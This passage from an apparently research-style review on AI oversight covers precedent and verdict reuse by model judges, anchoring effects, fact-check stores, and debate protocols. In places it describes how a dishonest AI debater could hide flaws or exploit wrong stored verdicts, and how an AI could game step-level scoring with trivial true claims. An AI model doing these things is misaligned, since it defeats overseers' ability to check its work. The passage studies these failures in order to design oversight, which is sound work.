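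Yao and colleagues offer two explanations, both consistent with their results. The model may infer from the stronger cases that the request lacks something, even if the policy does not require it, or the stronger cases may simply make the model apply a stricter standard.

They then repeated the test with six other models. In many of the first near-copies, the decision depended on a different criterion from the one that made the request a close call, so the researchers also wrote a set in which only the close-call criterion changed. The table gives both effects in percentage points, with brackets around values that were not distinguishable from zero.

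| Model | Label effect | Label effect, same criterion | Facts contrast | Facts contrast, same criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
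| GPT-6.1 Sol | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The largest Claude and GPT models, Opus and Sol, did not follow the recorded decisions, and Sol shifted slightly against them. But the facts of the old cases strongly affected both models' judgments. An average effect near zero can also hide shifts in opposite directions. For example, with the second set of near-copies, "approve" labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20 others.

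Instructions only partly reduced the label effect. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the answer reduced its label effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29.1. In a separate test with invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the label effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

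The effect of a precedent's label also depends on how similar the precedent is to the new case. When the precedents were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, chosen at random, the label effect was 6.3 points and could have been due to chance. The facts contrast was still −16.7 points. A better retriever finds more similar precedents, so it may also make the model more likely to follow a wrong label.

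In a more realistic test, Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies in a store and used a keyword search to pick three for each request. Reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points towards the wrong labels. When they removed each request's own near-copies from the store, the shift was still 15.6 points. Opus and Sol showed no clear shift.

The two larger models, Sol and Opus, did worse when they were shown correct precedents. Three people who had not helped to write the requests judged 40 of them from the policies alone and agreed on an answer for 39. Without precedents, Sol matched their answer 94.9 percent of the time. When the search supplied correctly labelled cases, agreement with the human answers fell by 15.4 points for Sol and 19.7 points for Opus. Opus's agreement was 12.0 points higher with reversed labels than with correct ones.

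This does not prove that Opus and Sol made more mistakes. The policy did not directly decide the answer for 35 of the 40 requests that the annotators read, and another three people might have settled on different answers. But the people and the models had the same written policy, and the cases that the search returned applied it correctly, so there was no obvious reason to change so many answers.

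### Why precedents helped in one study and not in the other

Chen and Zhang's results seem to support showing judges precedents, and Yao and colleagues' results seem to be a reason for caution, but the judges in the two studies had different tasks.

In the Reddit task, the standard was whatever the moderators did, and the written guidelines covered only part of it. Past decisions therefore gave the judges information they could not get elsewhere. A health agency may also have unwritten rules. If its reviewers have always struck out "clinically proven" for claims based on a single trial, a new judge can learn this only from old cases. In the refund task, the standard was the policy, and the model had all of it. A correct past decision only showed the same policy applied to different facts.

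The choice of cases also affects the results. Chen and Zhang sampled comments at random, so many were probably easy. Yao and colleagues kept only requests that DeepSeek could not decide consistently, where a small influence can change the result. Most of an overseer's cases will be easier than these, so earlier decisions will affect them less. But earlier decisions will also help less with easier cases, because an overseer has the most reason to look for a precedent when a case is hard.

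Yao and colleagues' models and the participants in Chen and Zhang's non-binding version were shown precedents but were free to depart from them. In four of Chen and Zhang's five groups, these participants did no better than people with written rules. The clear gains in those groups came from taking the final decision away from the judge.

An overseer can do that only if the stored verdicts are reliable. If a binding precedent is wrong, the judge can object only by calling it irrelevant. A judge who is allowed to set precedents aside can correct the mistake, but can also reject a sound precedent for a bad reason.

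### When the old verdict is about the same output

Sometimes the earlier decision is about the same output the judge is assessing, as when an overseer rechecks an old entry, audits a reused verdict or asks for a second opinion. Seeing the old verdict may bias the judge towards it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in eight model judges. The judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the prompt, the researchers also told the judges that the text was a revision and gave them the attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

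Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw an earlier failing grade. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped the most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's pass rate fell by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. On one story, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered GPT-4.1's new score about as much as an earlier 3.9 did. The presence of a failing grade seemed to matter more than its value, though the attempt number may also have contributed.

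A second test used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the classifier's label, but only 25 when the prompt included it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent, and about one in ten of its correct judgments changed to the supplied label.

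Warnings had mixed results. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier label removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 messages, but seven correct judgments still switched to the wrong label. The same kind of warning did not help when judges gave a single text a numerical score, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out the old score.

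An auditor rechecking a stored verdict should therefore not see it before reaching a new one. A recheck that corrects half as many mistakes wastes a careful judge's time, and its agreement with the old verdict would look like independent support when it isn't. The overseer can still save time by giving the auditor the evidence behind the old verdict, and can compare the two verdicts afterwards.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that the score a model gives can also shift with the order of the items in the grading instructions and with the score attached to a reference answer. The second effect is relevant to precedents because a graded example is a reference answer with a score.

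### When the judge has just decided other cases

Earlier decisions can influence a model even when nobody presents them as precedents. Running many cases through one conversation is cheaper than starting a new one each time, but the model can then see all the previous answers. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models on yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each question came either alone or after 5 to 50 others whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

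A history of mostly "no" answers changed the share of "no" answers by 11 percentage points on average. An evenly split history changed it by 10 points, and a history of mostly "yes" answers changed the share of "yes" answers by 5. In 15 percent of the combinations of model, question and history, the most common answer differed from the one the model gave without a history. The effect was about twice as strong on questions where the model had initially been unsure. Five earlier questions had as much effect as fifty, and the position of the one-sided answers in the conversation made no difference.

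The direction of the shift is less certain than its existence. Temkit interprets the results as a pull towards the earlier answers and, overall, towards "no". But by the paper's own formula, the negative average score means that judgments moved away from the earlier answers. In a separate test of two models on the code questions, both kinds of history made "yes" more likely. A correction that assumes the effect always goes one way would therefore be unwise.

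The remedy is the same whichever direction the effect runs. Temkit recommends a new conversation for each item. If that costs too much, mixing items that probably deserve "yes" with items that probably deserve "no" may help, but it does not remove the effect, which also appeared with evenly split histories. An overseer who shows precedents should have the judge decide each case in a separate conversation, so that the judge sees only the precedents chosen for their relevance.

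### Judges with a memory

Some developers give a model judge a lasting memory of past cases, but this is still unusual. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), most judges that work in several steps keep only short notes on the current case, such as search results or a summary of a long interaction, and few build up experience to use in later cases.

*MemAlign*, from the data company Databricks, describes a system of the same name in which an expert reviews some of a judge's decisions and says in ordinary language what was wrong with them. The system turns these comments into general principles and also keeps individual examples, especially cases the judge got wrong. For each new case, the judge receives all the principles and the most similar examples. Users can delete or overwrite records when a standard changes.

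Databricks gave MemAlign up to 50 examples with feedback and compared it with software that automatically rewrites a judge's instructions. Most of MemAlign's advantage came from not repeating known mistakes. On examples it had already seen, it often scored above 90 percent, while the other methods tended to level off between 70 and 90. On new examples, it was better at judging whether answers were correct and about the same on the other criteria.

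Nosov, Martinović and colleagues describe one use in more detail in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*. Their AI judges graded data analyses written by Databricks' coding assistant, scoring each from 1 to 3 on nine criteria. Experts had graded 50 of the analyses. On some criteria the judges' grades were far from the experts', partly because the judges were too generous.

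With MemAlign, the average gap shrank from 0.68 to 0.18 points on how well the assistant had trained its models, and from 0.47 to 0.05 on how it had handled missing data. The gap also clearly shrank on a third criterion, but not on the other six. On one of those six, exploring the data, it may have grown. The experts had disagreed most about that criterion, so their comments gave the judge no consistent standard to learn.

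When the team removed the stored examples and kept only the principles, the judge's grades for handling missing data did not improve, and its grades for record-keeping became much less accurate, with the gap growing from 0.06 to 0.40 points. The principles seem to have misled the judge without cases to show where they applied. The team had expected the examples to help little, because 50 analyses are too few to include a close match for every new one.

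These are a vendor's reports on its own product, and they use few examples. Nosov and colleagues also appear to have calculated their margins of error from resamples of 100 analyses drawn from only 50, which would make the margins about 30 percent too narrow. The three large improvements would probably still hold with corrected margins. They are consistent with Chen and Zhang's results, because here too the experts had a standard that the written criteria did not fully express.

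Databricks warns elsewhere that more memory does not automatically make a system better. The system can learn the wrong lesson from poor records, and the right record is harder to find in a larger store.

### People who read earlier decisions

Human judges may give precedents too little weight or too much. The clearest example of too little weight comes from an experiment by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Half received a precedent for upholding the conviction, and half received one for overturning it. The researchers also described the defendant as either remorseful or defiant, which had no legal relevance. Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in *Judge AI*.

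On average, the judges gave the precedent little weight and were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant. Law students in a later experiment followed the precedent more closely, and so did GPT-4o. Posner and Saran do not conclude that the students and the model were better judges, since experienced judges may have good reasons to depart from a rule that leads to a bad result. But calling a precedent binding evidently does not make people follow it, whereas in Chen and Zhang's study a program enforced the rule.

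Research on AI advice provides evidence of too much deference. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each person wrote down an answer, talked to a language model and then answered again. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

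The conversations raised people's accuracy from about 56 to 71 percent, still below the model's 75 percent. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53 to 81 percent. It also rose when the model was wrong, though by less, and having people write down their own answer first did not prevent this.

In effect, a verdict store is also an adviser that is right most of the time. Suppose that the retrieved precedent points to the right answer in a share *a* of cases. The judge rejects a wrong precedent with probability *d* and a right one with probability *f*. If there are only two possible answers, the judge's accuracy is

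a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × d

Copying the precedent would give an accuracy of *a*, so the judge improves on it only if

(1 − a) × d > a × f

Recchia and colleagues' figures give rough values for *d* and *f*. Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, so *d* was 37.5 percent. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18 percent of the model's right answers, which is *f*. In total, they gained 72 correct answers and lost about 100.

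The condition becomes harder to meet as the stored precedents become more accurate. If 95 percent of precedents point the right way and the judge catches 37.5 percent of the rest, the judge must reject fewer than 2 percent of the good ones to do better than copying. People would probably defer more to a source that is right so often, which would lower both *d* and *f*. The judges in this experiment were not experts in the subjects, and they were talking to a model that could argue back. A careful specialist reading a written precedent may do much better, but the overseer should measure this before paying for specialist review.

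Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not clearly higher (73 percent, against 69 percent for the others), and the probabilities they gave were slightly less reliable. Showing a judge one precedent on each side may have similar effects.

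Searching for more evidence doesn't always help either. In a second study, participants who read the model's long answers and then searched online became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A judge who reads a precedent before searching for evidence may likewise find mainly evidence that supports the precedent.

### When a precedent informs and when it sways

A precedent can inform a judge by providing information about the new case or the standard that the judge would not otherwise have, but it can also sway the judge's decision without providing a reason to change it.

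In some formal models of legal precedent, which Yao and colleagues mention, a past decision also settles any later case where the side that won has an equally strong or stronger argument. If an agency refused to print a claim supported by two good trials, then to be consistent it must also refuse a similar claim supported by only one. But if it accepted the claim with two trials, that decision doesn't settle whether one is enough. The rules for carrying over a verdict between stronger and weaker claims are also one-way.

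By this test, a correct precedent does not settle a borderline request if it approves a stronger request or denies a weaker one. Yet DeepSeek's approval rate fell from 51.5 percent to 40.0 percent when it was shown stronger requests that were rightly approved, and to 32.1 percent when it was shown weaker ones that were rightly denied. Neither set of precedents justified stricter decisions. The comparison is rough because some of the near-copies used as precedents differed from the request in kind, not just in strength.

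The earlier cases that should have settled the request were mislabeled. If the company had really approved a refund for a crooked shower head, refusing one for failing hot water would be inconsistent. DeepSeek's approval rate rose to 76.7 percent in such cases. Its reasoning was sound but relied on a false record, and the written policy should have taken priority.

A stored reason helps a judge see whether a precedent applies. If the judge rejected the vitamin D claim because it rested on one small trial, that decision is no reason to reject a zinc claim backed by three large trials. Databricks tested whether explanations help on a single criterion by giving MemAlign written feedback, grades or both. With five or fewer examples, feedback worked slightly better than grades, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew.

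Binding precedents are therefore likely to help when the answer depends on an unwritten standard and the stored decisions come from the people who set it. They add less, and can distort the decision, when the judge already has the full policy or the medical trials that settle the case. It is then safer for the judge to decide without precedents and compare the result with similar cases afterwards. A conflict would be a reason to look again at both decisions.

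The overseer can also measure whether precedents help by having the same model judge each case in a sample twice, in separate conversations, once with precedents and once without. The overseer then sends only the cases where the two decisions differ to a careful judge who has seen neither decision, since cases where they agree cannot affect the comparison. Suppose 40 decisions differ and the version with precedents is right in 28 of them. If precedents made no difference to accuracy, a result at least that good would occur only about 1 percent of the time. If the version with precedents is right in about 20, the precedents are changing decisions without improving them.

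## What carries over from short factual claims to arguments written by AI?

Most of the evidence on matching claims to earlier verdicts comes from tweets and political speeches, where a claim usually fits in one sentence. An AI system that recommends a policy or reports on an experiment writes an argument, in which many claims together are meant to support a conclusion. An overseer can look up earlier verdicts on each claim separately, but someone still has to decide whether the claims support the conclusion.

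### How the two settings differ

| | Fact-checked claims | Arguments written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A sentence or a short post | Dozens or hundreds of connected steps |
| Context | The speaker and date usually make the meaning clear | Steps depend on earlier definitions, assumptions and results |
| Repetition | Viral rumours and politicians' favourite lines recur | Background facts recur, but many steps concern only the case at hand |
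| Authors | Many people with different habits | Often copies of one model, with the same blind spots |
| Agreed answer | Often exists | May not exist for questions of relevance or strength |
| Verdict | A label such as "false" or "half true" | Often a probability, or a conclusion that holds only under certain assumptions |

The next table predicts how the main fact-checking results would carry over. These are predictions because the experiments did not use long AI arguments.

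| Result from fact-checking | For AI arguments | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching by meaning finds most reworded claims | Transfers to factual steps | A factual step that makes sense alone is an ordinary claim |
| Ordinary paraphrasing by a model rarely hides a claim | Transfers | AI arguments are also fluent and correctly spelled |
| Models accept matches that only share a topic | Transfers, and may get worse | All the steps of an argument tend to share a topic |
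| Verdicts carry over between stronger and weaker claims in one direction only | Transfers to single steps | The rule doesn't cover whether the steps support the conclusion |
| A stored answer saves days of work | Weakens | Fewer steps have a stored answer |
| The right entry is in the top ten for over 90 percent of English posts | Fails as a forecast | Every post in that test had a match, and many steps will have none |
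| Existing databases hold plenty of useful verdicts | Fails | Most of those verdicts are "false", while most steps in a plausible argument are true |

The last row means an overseer would have to build much of the store from scratch, since only 4.3 percent of the sampled ClaimReview verdicts confirm a claim. Even where the general result transfers, scores may drop. The score of the best search model Magomere and colleagues tested fell from about 0.97 on tweets to 0.64 on longer messages.

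### How often a model repeats its claims

The clearest example of reusing verdicts on a model's own claims comes from *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a system used to train a medical model. The system splits each of the model's answers into separate claims, and an AI agent searches clinical guidelines and similar sources to label each one supported, refuted or uncertain. Because one round of training can produce thousands of claims, the system stores the labels. For each new claim, it first looks for an identical stored claim, then uses embeddings to look for one with the same meaning. As the store grew, the share of claims with a match rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent, and the number of searches by the agent fell by about 85 percent.

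The share is high because the model answers the same clinical question many times during training and repeats the same facts in different words. A deployed assistant that answers many different questions would probably repeat itself less. The figure also includes false matches. The developers acknowledge that the system may treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same, but they give no error rate. They respond by grouping similar claims and giving less weight to those that matter little to the answer. This limits the damage from errors on minor points, but it doesn't check the dose, so a false match on a central claim still has its full effect.

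*MS-TTRL* (2026) describes a stricter kind of reuse, for training on problems with several correct solutions. The system stores each answer to a problem as correct, wrong or undecided, and rechecks only the undecided ones when the problem comes up again. An overseer could adopt the "undecided" label to avoid forcing a verdict after one inconclusive check. However, if the verifier wrongly marks an answer as correct, the system won't recheck it.

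*Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes a chain of AI agents that write and then review answers. Each agent could reuse stored responses, and 46 to 50 percent of lookups found one. The rate was lowest for the agent that wrote the first drafts, supposedly because its false statements varied more. If falsehoods vary more than truths, a store of rejected claims will catch fewer of them than the overall hit rate suggests. But the gap in hit rates is about 11 lookups in 310 and could be due to chance.

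These rates are far above the 2.5 percent of sentences in political transcripts that a stored verdict could settle. None of them measures how often a model's claims recur across unrelated tasks, which an overseer of a general assistant would need to know.

Claims that rarely recur are also hard to audit. *Many Steps into One* gives a formula for how many audits an entry needs if audits are the only reason to trust it. Suppose that a good entry is right 95 percent of the time and a bad one 75 percent, and that the overseer accepts a 5 percent risk of trusting a bad one. The information from one audit is

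0.95 × ln(0.95/0.75) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.144

and the number of audits needed is roughly ln(1/0.05)/0.144, or 21. If the overseer audits 5 percent of uses, the entry must come up more than 400 times before the facts change. Few steps in a specialised argument will recur that often, so the overseer has to rely on the quality of the original check.

### A twelve-step argument

Suppose the health agency asks its assistant how to reduce flu in care homes. The assistant recommends giving every resident a daily vitamin D tablet for six months each winter. It supports this with twelve steps, and the overseer looks each one up:

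| | Step | Stored verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The region's care homes have 4,000 residents | True |
| 2 | About 10 percent of them catch flu each winter | True, once "them" is clear |
| 3 | Vitamin D supports the immune system | True |
| 4 | In one trial, older adults who took it daily caught flu slightly less often | True, once "it" is clear |
| 5 | The reduction was about a tenth | None |
| 6 | The same reduction here would prevent about 40 cases | None |
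| 7 | Each case costs about $900 to treat | True |
| 8 | The tablets cost 3 cents a day | None |
| 9 | Six months' supply for everyone would cost about $22,000 | None |
| 10 | Treating those cases would cost $36,000 | None |
| 11 | The tablets are safe for older adults | True, but for a lower dose |
| 12 | Care-home staff already hand out daily medicines | True |

The store of verified judgments settles six steps. Steps 6, 9 and 10 are arithmetic, which a program can recalculate. That leaves steps 5, 8 and 11 for a judge. Step 11 could easily be matched to a stored judgment by mistake, because the wording is the same except for the missing dose.

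Even the six settled steps need preparation, because words like "them" and "it" are unclear outside the argument. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a five-part procedure to turn a model's answer into claims that stand alone. A language model splits each sentence into single claims, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, and restores missing links of time, cause and comparison. It then adds any background the claim depends on and checks that the result is concrete enough to verify. The researchers used a small model, Llama 3 8B, for all five parts and applied the procedure to 170 answers to questions based on misleading Japanese social media posts.

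Step 6 shows why the missing links matter. Written out, it becomes "If daily vitamin D reduced flu by a tenth among 4,000 care-home residents, 10 percent of whom would otherwise catch it, there would be about 40 fewer cases." This is true whether or not the tablets work. Without the "if" clause, the sentence is a prediction that one trial can hardly support. A program that drops the condition could store the prediction as true.

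Arguments also contain statements that their author does not endorse, such as an objection or an assumption made only to refute it. *Baichuan-M3* deals with a simple version of this problem. When the model discusses a multiple-choice question, the system ignores the wrong options the model repeats, so they don't count as false claims. In a longer argument, it can be much harder to tell which statements the author is asserting.

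### True steps and a bad conclusion

Step 3 is true but adds almost nothing, because supporting the immune system is not the same as preventing flu. If an overseer scores an argument by its share of verified steps, an AI system can improve its score by adding statements like this one. The Baichuan-M3 paper warns of the same problem in training, where a model can lower its measured error rate by adding correct but unimportant facts.

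All twelve steps can also be true while the conclusion is wrong. Suppose doctors already prescribe vitamin D to most care-home residents to protect their bones. The extra tablets would then prevent few cases of flu, and the agency would probably lose money. No step mentions the prescriptions, so even judging all twelve correctly would not reveal the mistake.

The overseer therefore needs a separate judgment on whether the steps support the conclusion. That judgment is hard to reuse because it depends on everything else that is relevant. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a more advanced AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. A stored verdict could confirm that the experiment took place and its results are correct, but the overseer would have to judge the experiment's relevance again for each new system.

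Ought's experiment with film reviews shows how easily judges miss a gap between true steps and a conclusion. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations. A second expert chose quotations that counted against each step. Other people then judged each step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. An argument passed only if every step passed.

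Ought tested 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. With settings that Ought chose after seeing the results, 11 arguments passed. Ten of those were for true claims, but the other 14 arguments for true claims failed. With two other settings, only about 60 percent of the arguments that passed were for true claims.

In one example, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims said that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The judges did not notice that evidence was missing, and the second expert could not point this out, because no quotation shows that something is absent. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false arguments that passed under one setting.

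Quotations taken out of context caused a similar problem. Some made a false claim look more than 60 percent likely, while the whole review made it look less than 10 percent likely. If the overseer stored a judgment based only on the quotation, that judgment would be right given the quotation but would mislead any reader who also had the review.

### What shared errors do to twelve verdicts

Suppose the store did hold a verdict for every step, and that each reused verdict is sound 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all twelve are sound is

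0.98^12 ≈ 0.78

so more than a fifth of such arguments would contain at least one unsound verdict. To get 95 percent confidence in all twelve, each would have to be about 99.6 percent reliable. With the 10.6 percent of unsound verdicts in the earlier cost example, all twelve would be sound only 26 percent of the time.

Errors are rarely independent, and when an argument needs every step to be right, this can help. If the twelve verdicts always fail together, all are sound 98 percent of the time. If a shared cause makes all twelve fail 1 percent of the time, and each also has a 1 percent chance of failing on its own, all are sound 0.99 × 0.99^12, or about 88 percent, of the time. If no two ever fail together, all are sound 76 percent of the time.

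Shared errors do more harm when the overseer treats several results as separate support for one conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written research papers, each of which provides evidence that the next AI system is safe. Suppose that each paper has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and that the overseer is badly misled only if all ten are. If the errors are independent, the chance of being badly misled is one in ten billion. If all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance is one in ten.

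AI research is likely to contain shared errors because copies of a model have the same weights and training data, human reviewers have similar biases, and research papers borrow each other's assumptions and methods. Training on human approval also removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Some of the remaining mistakes may be unlike any a person would make. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A store of past human errors would be of little help with such a mistake.

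A verdict store adds another shared cause, because one wrong entry can support all ten papers. But its log can also show some of the overlap. If it shows that all ten papers used the same stored verdict on the theory, the overseer can treat them as depending on a single check. It would not show an assumption that nobody had written down as a claim.

### Debate and flaws that nobody can find

Debate is an attempt to judge long arguments without checking every step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to take turns making short statements. A human then judges which one gave the most true and useful information.

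*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a debate can narrow a hard question. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second system, the critic, looks for flaws. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the calculation, and the critic objects to a step that calls a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version of the library, so the judge only has to check a version number.

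The debaters explore only part of the argument because all of it may be too long to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may have a short route to an answer even when an explanation a person could check would be impossibly long.

This works only if an honest debater can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human participants and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a serious error that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but finding them is extremely difficult. A dishonest debater can deny that it has any, and split the denial into two parts:

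1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one part must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could also find the factors. Splitting the range again doesn't help. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument.

Barnes and Christiano also describe a general way for a dishonest debater to build a large argument without having to know which parts are false. The debater picks many sub-claims that each support the answer, would probably be true if the answer were right, and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The participants managed to do this for all the physics problems they had been studying.

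Random checks are unlikely to find a single mistake in a long argument. If one of 4,096 steps is wrong, checking 100 at random finds it only 2.4 percent of the time. The judge may also need to distinguish between very close probabilities. In two partly completed honest arguments, the largest disagreement on any final question was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 percent. A stored verdict of "true" would not separate these, and neither would a verdict that is only 98 percent reliable.

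Debate has a remedy for arguments whose steps are all true but misleading. Barnes and Christiano add a question to each round, asking which answer the statements so far support. In the care-home example, the honest debater could use this question to bring up the existing prescriptions.

### A debate about probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address the obfuscated arguments problem with *prover-estimator debate*, which removes the need to find the flaw in an argument. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until the question is simple enough for a human to judge. The prover gets a larger reward for exposing larger errors in the estimates.

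Suppose one of twelve sub-claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 1/12 chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, and the estimate for it is off by only 1/12, or about 8 percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by about 1/144, or 0.7 points. The prover gains very little, so hiding the flaw no longer wins the debate.

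The price is that some correct arguments lose too. The method requires *stability*, which means that small doubts about the sub-claims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be no more than

ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose that a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of the studies support it. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. That is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all twelve of its steps, one wrong step is enough. Each step may have only a 1/12 chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion fails every time, so ρ is 12.

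An honest prover can lose with a correct argument if every available version of it is too fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish a correct fragile argument from an incorrect one. They also think people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being exactly right.

The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions. The estimator may need a lot of computation, because the bound on its running time includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims but about 69 billion for twelve, so a long argument has to be split a few pieces at a time. The July 2026 version of the main proof corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

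A newer method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a guarantee for each question instead of an average. The critic can either show that an argument is too fragile, which wins the debate, or choose a sub-claim at random using suitable probabilities. Suppose someone claims that most papers in a field support a conclusion, and cites two-thirds of the papers as evidence. If no majority supports the conclusion, at least a quarter of the cited papers must not support it. Each random choice then has at least a one in four chance of finding one of those papers, however many papers there are.

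With three levels of such sub-claims, the chance of following a false claim to the bottom level is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. About 190 runs would have a 95 percent chance of finding a false claim. If each claim depended on 99 others, checking every claim at the bottom level would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments.

### What stored verdicts could add to a debate

Each of those 190 runs ends with a question for a human judge. If 40 percent of the questions match a stored verdict, the judge answers only 114. The store is most useful for routine facts that come up in many debates, such as which version of a library a program uses, as long as somebody keeps the entries up to date.

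Storing earlier verdicts would not reduce the amount of searching needed to find a false sub-claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that, without further assumptions about human judgments, no method can find one with substantially fewer questions. A stored verdict answers one of those questions with less effort, but the debaters still have to reach the false sub-claim unless it is already on record.

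Errors in the store can hide the flaw. Suppose 4,000 of the 4,096 steps match verdicts of "true", and each verdict has a 2 percent chance of being unsound. About 80 of those verdicts would be unsound, so a single new mistake would be hard to tell apart from the store's errors. A dishonest debater who learned which entries were wrong could also build an argument around them.

The store of earlier judgments helps more when those judgments settle the argument's conclusion. If a judge has already confirmed that the quick test for prime numbers always works, and that RSA-2048 fails it, then an argument that RSA-2048 is prime must be wrong. The overseer can reject it without finding the bad step. But most new arguments are useful because nobody has settled their conclusions yet.

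How the judge treats stored verdicts would also matter. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic from the stronger side improved the judgments in three of five model pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a combined score for right and wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's statements. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge did much less checking once a critic took part. A judge could likewise accept a retrieved verdict without checking whether it applies.

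Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit and that later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. An overseer could therefore test stored verdicts by giving them to a critic who writes only one critique and must explain how each verdict applies.

No published study appears to have tested a verdict store in debate or iterated amplification. Ought (2018) planned to delay its large experiments until it had software that could reuse people's earlier answers, but then ran them without this feature. Baichuan-M3's system comes closest in practice, but it judges separate medical facts and has no debaters.

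### Why a proved lemma is safer to reuse

Mathematicians often reuse earlier results as *lemmas*, which are proved statements that help to prove others. In a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks proofs written in a formal language, a lemma includes its exact conditions. For example, a lemma might state that the square root of x² is x for every real number x that is at least zero. To use it for x = −3, someone would have to prove that −3 is at least zero. The software would correctly reject the attempt, since the square root of (−3)² is 3, not −3. Step 11 of the care-home argument has no such protection, because nothing forces the assistant to state a dose.

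A valid proof also stays valid when somebody adds a premise, whereas the care-home argument fails as soon as somebody mentions the existing prescriptions. An overseer can therefore store "this conclusion follows from these premises" as a permanent verdict on a formal proof, but the same verdict on an informal argument is only a judgment on the evidence available at the time.

Exact conditions also explain why Ought's Affable prototype could evaluate every later expression in its formal language after two worked examples. Each use of a lemma doesn't add to the risk of error the way each separate human verdict does, because the same software checks every use. A bug in that software could still affect many proofs at once.

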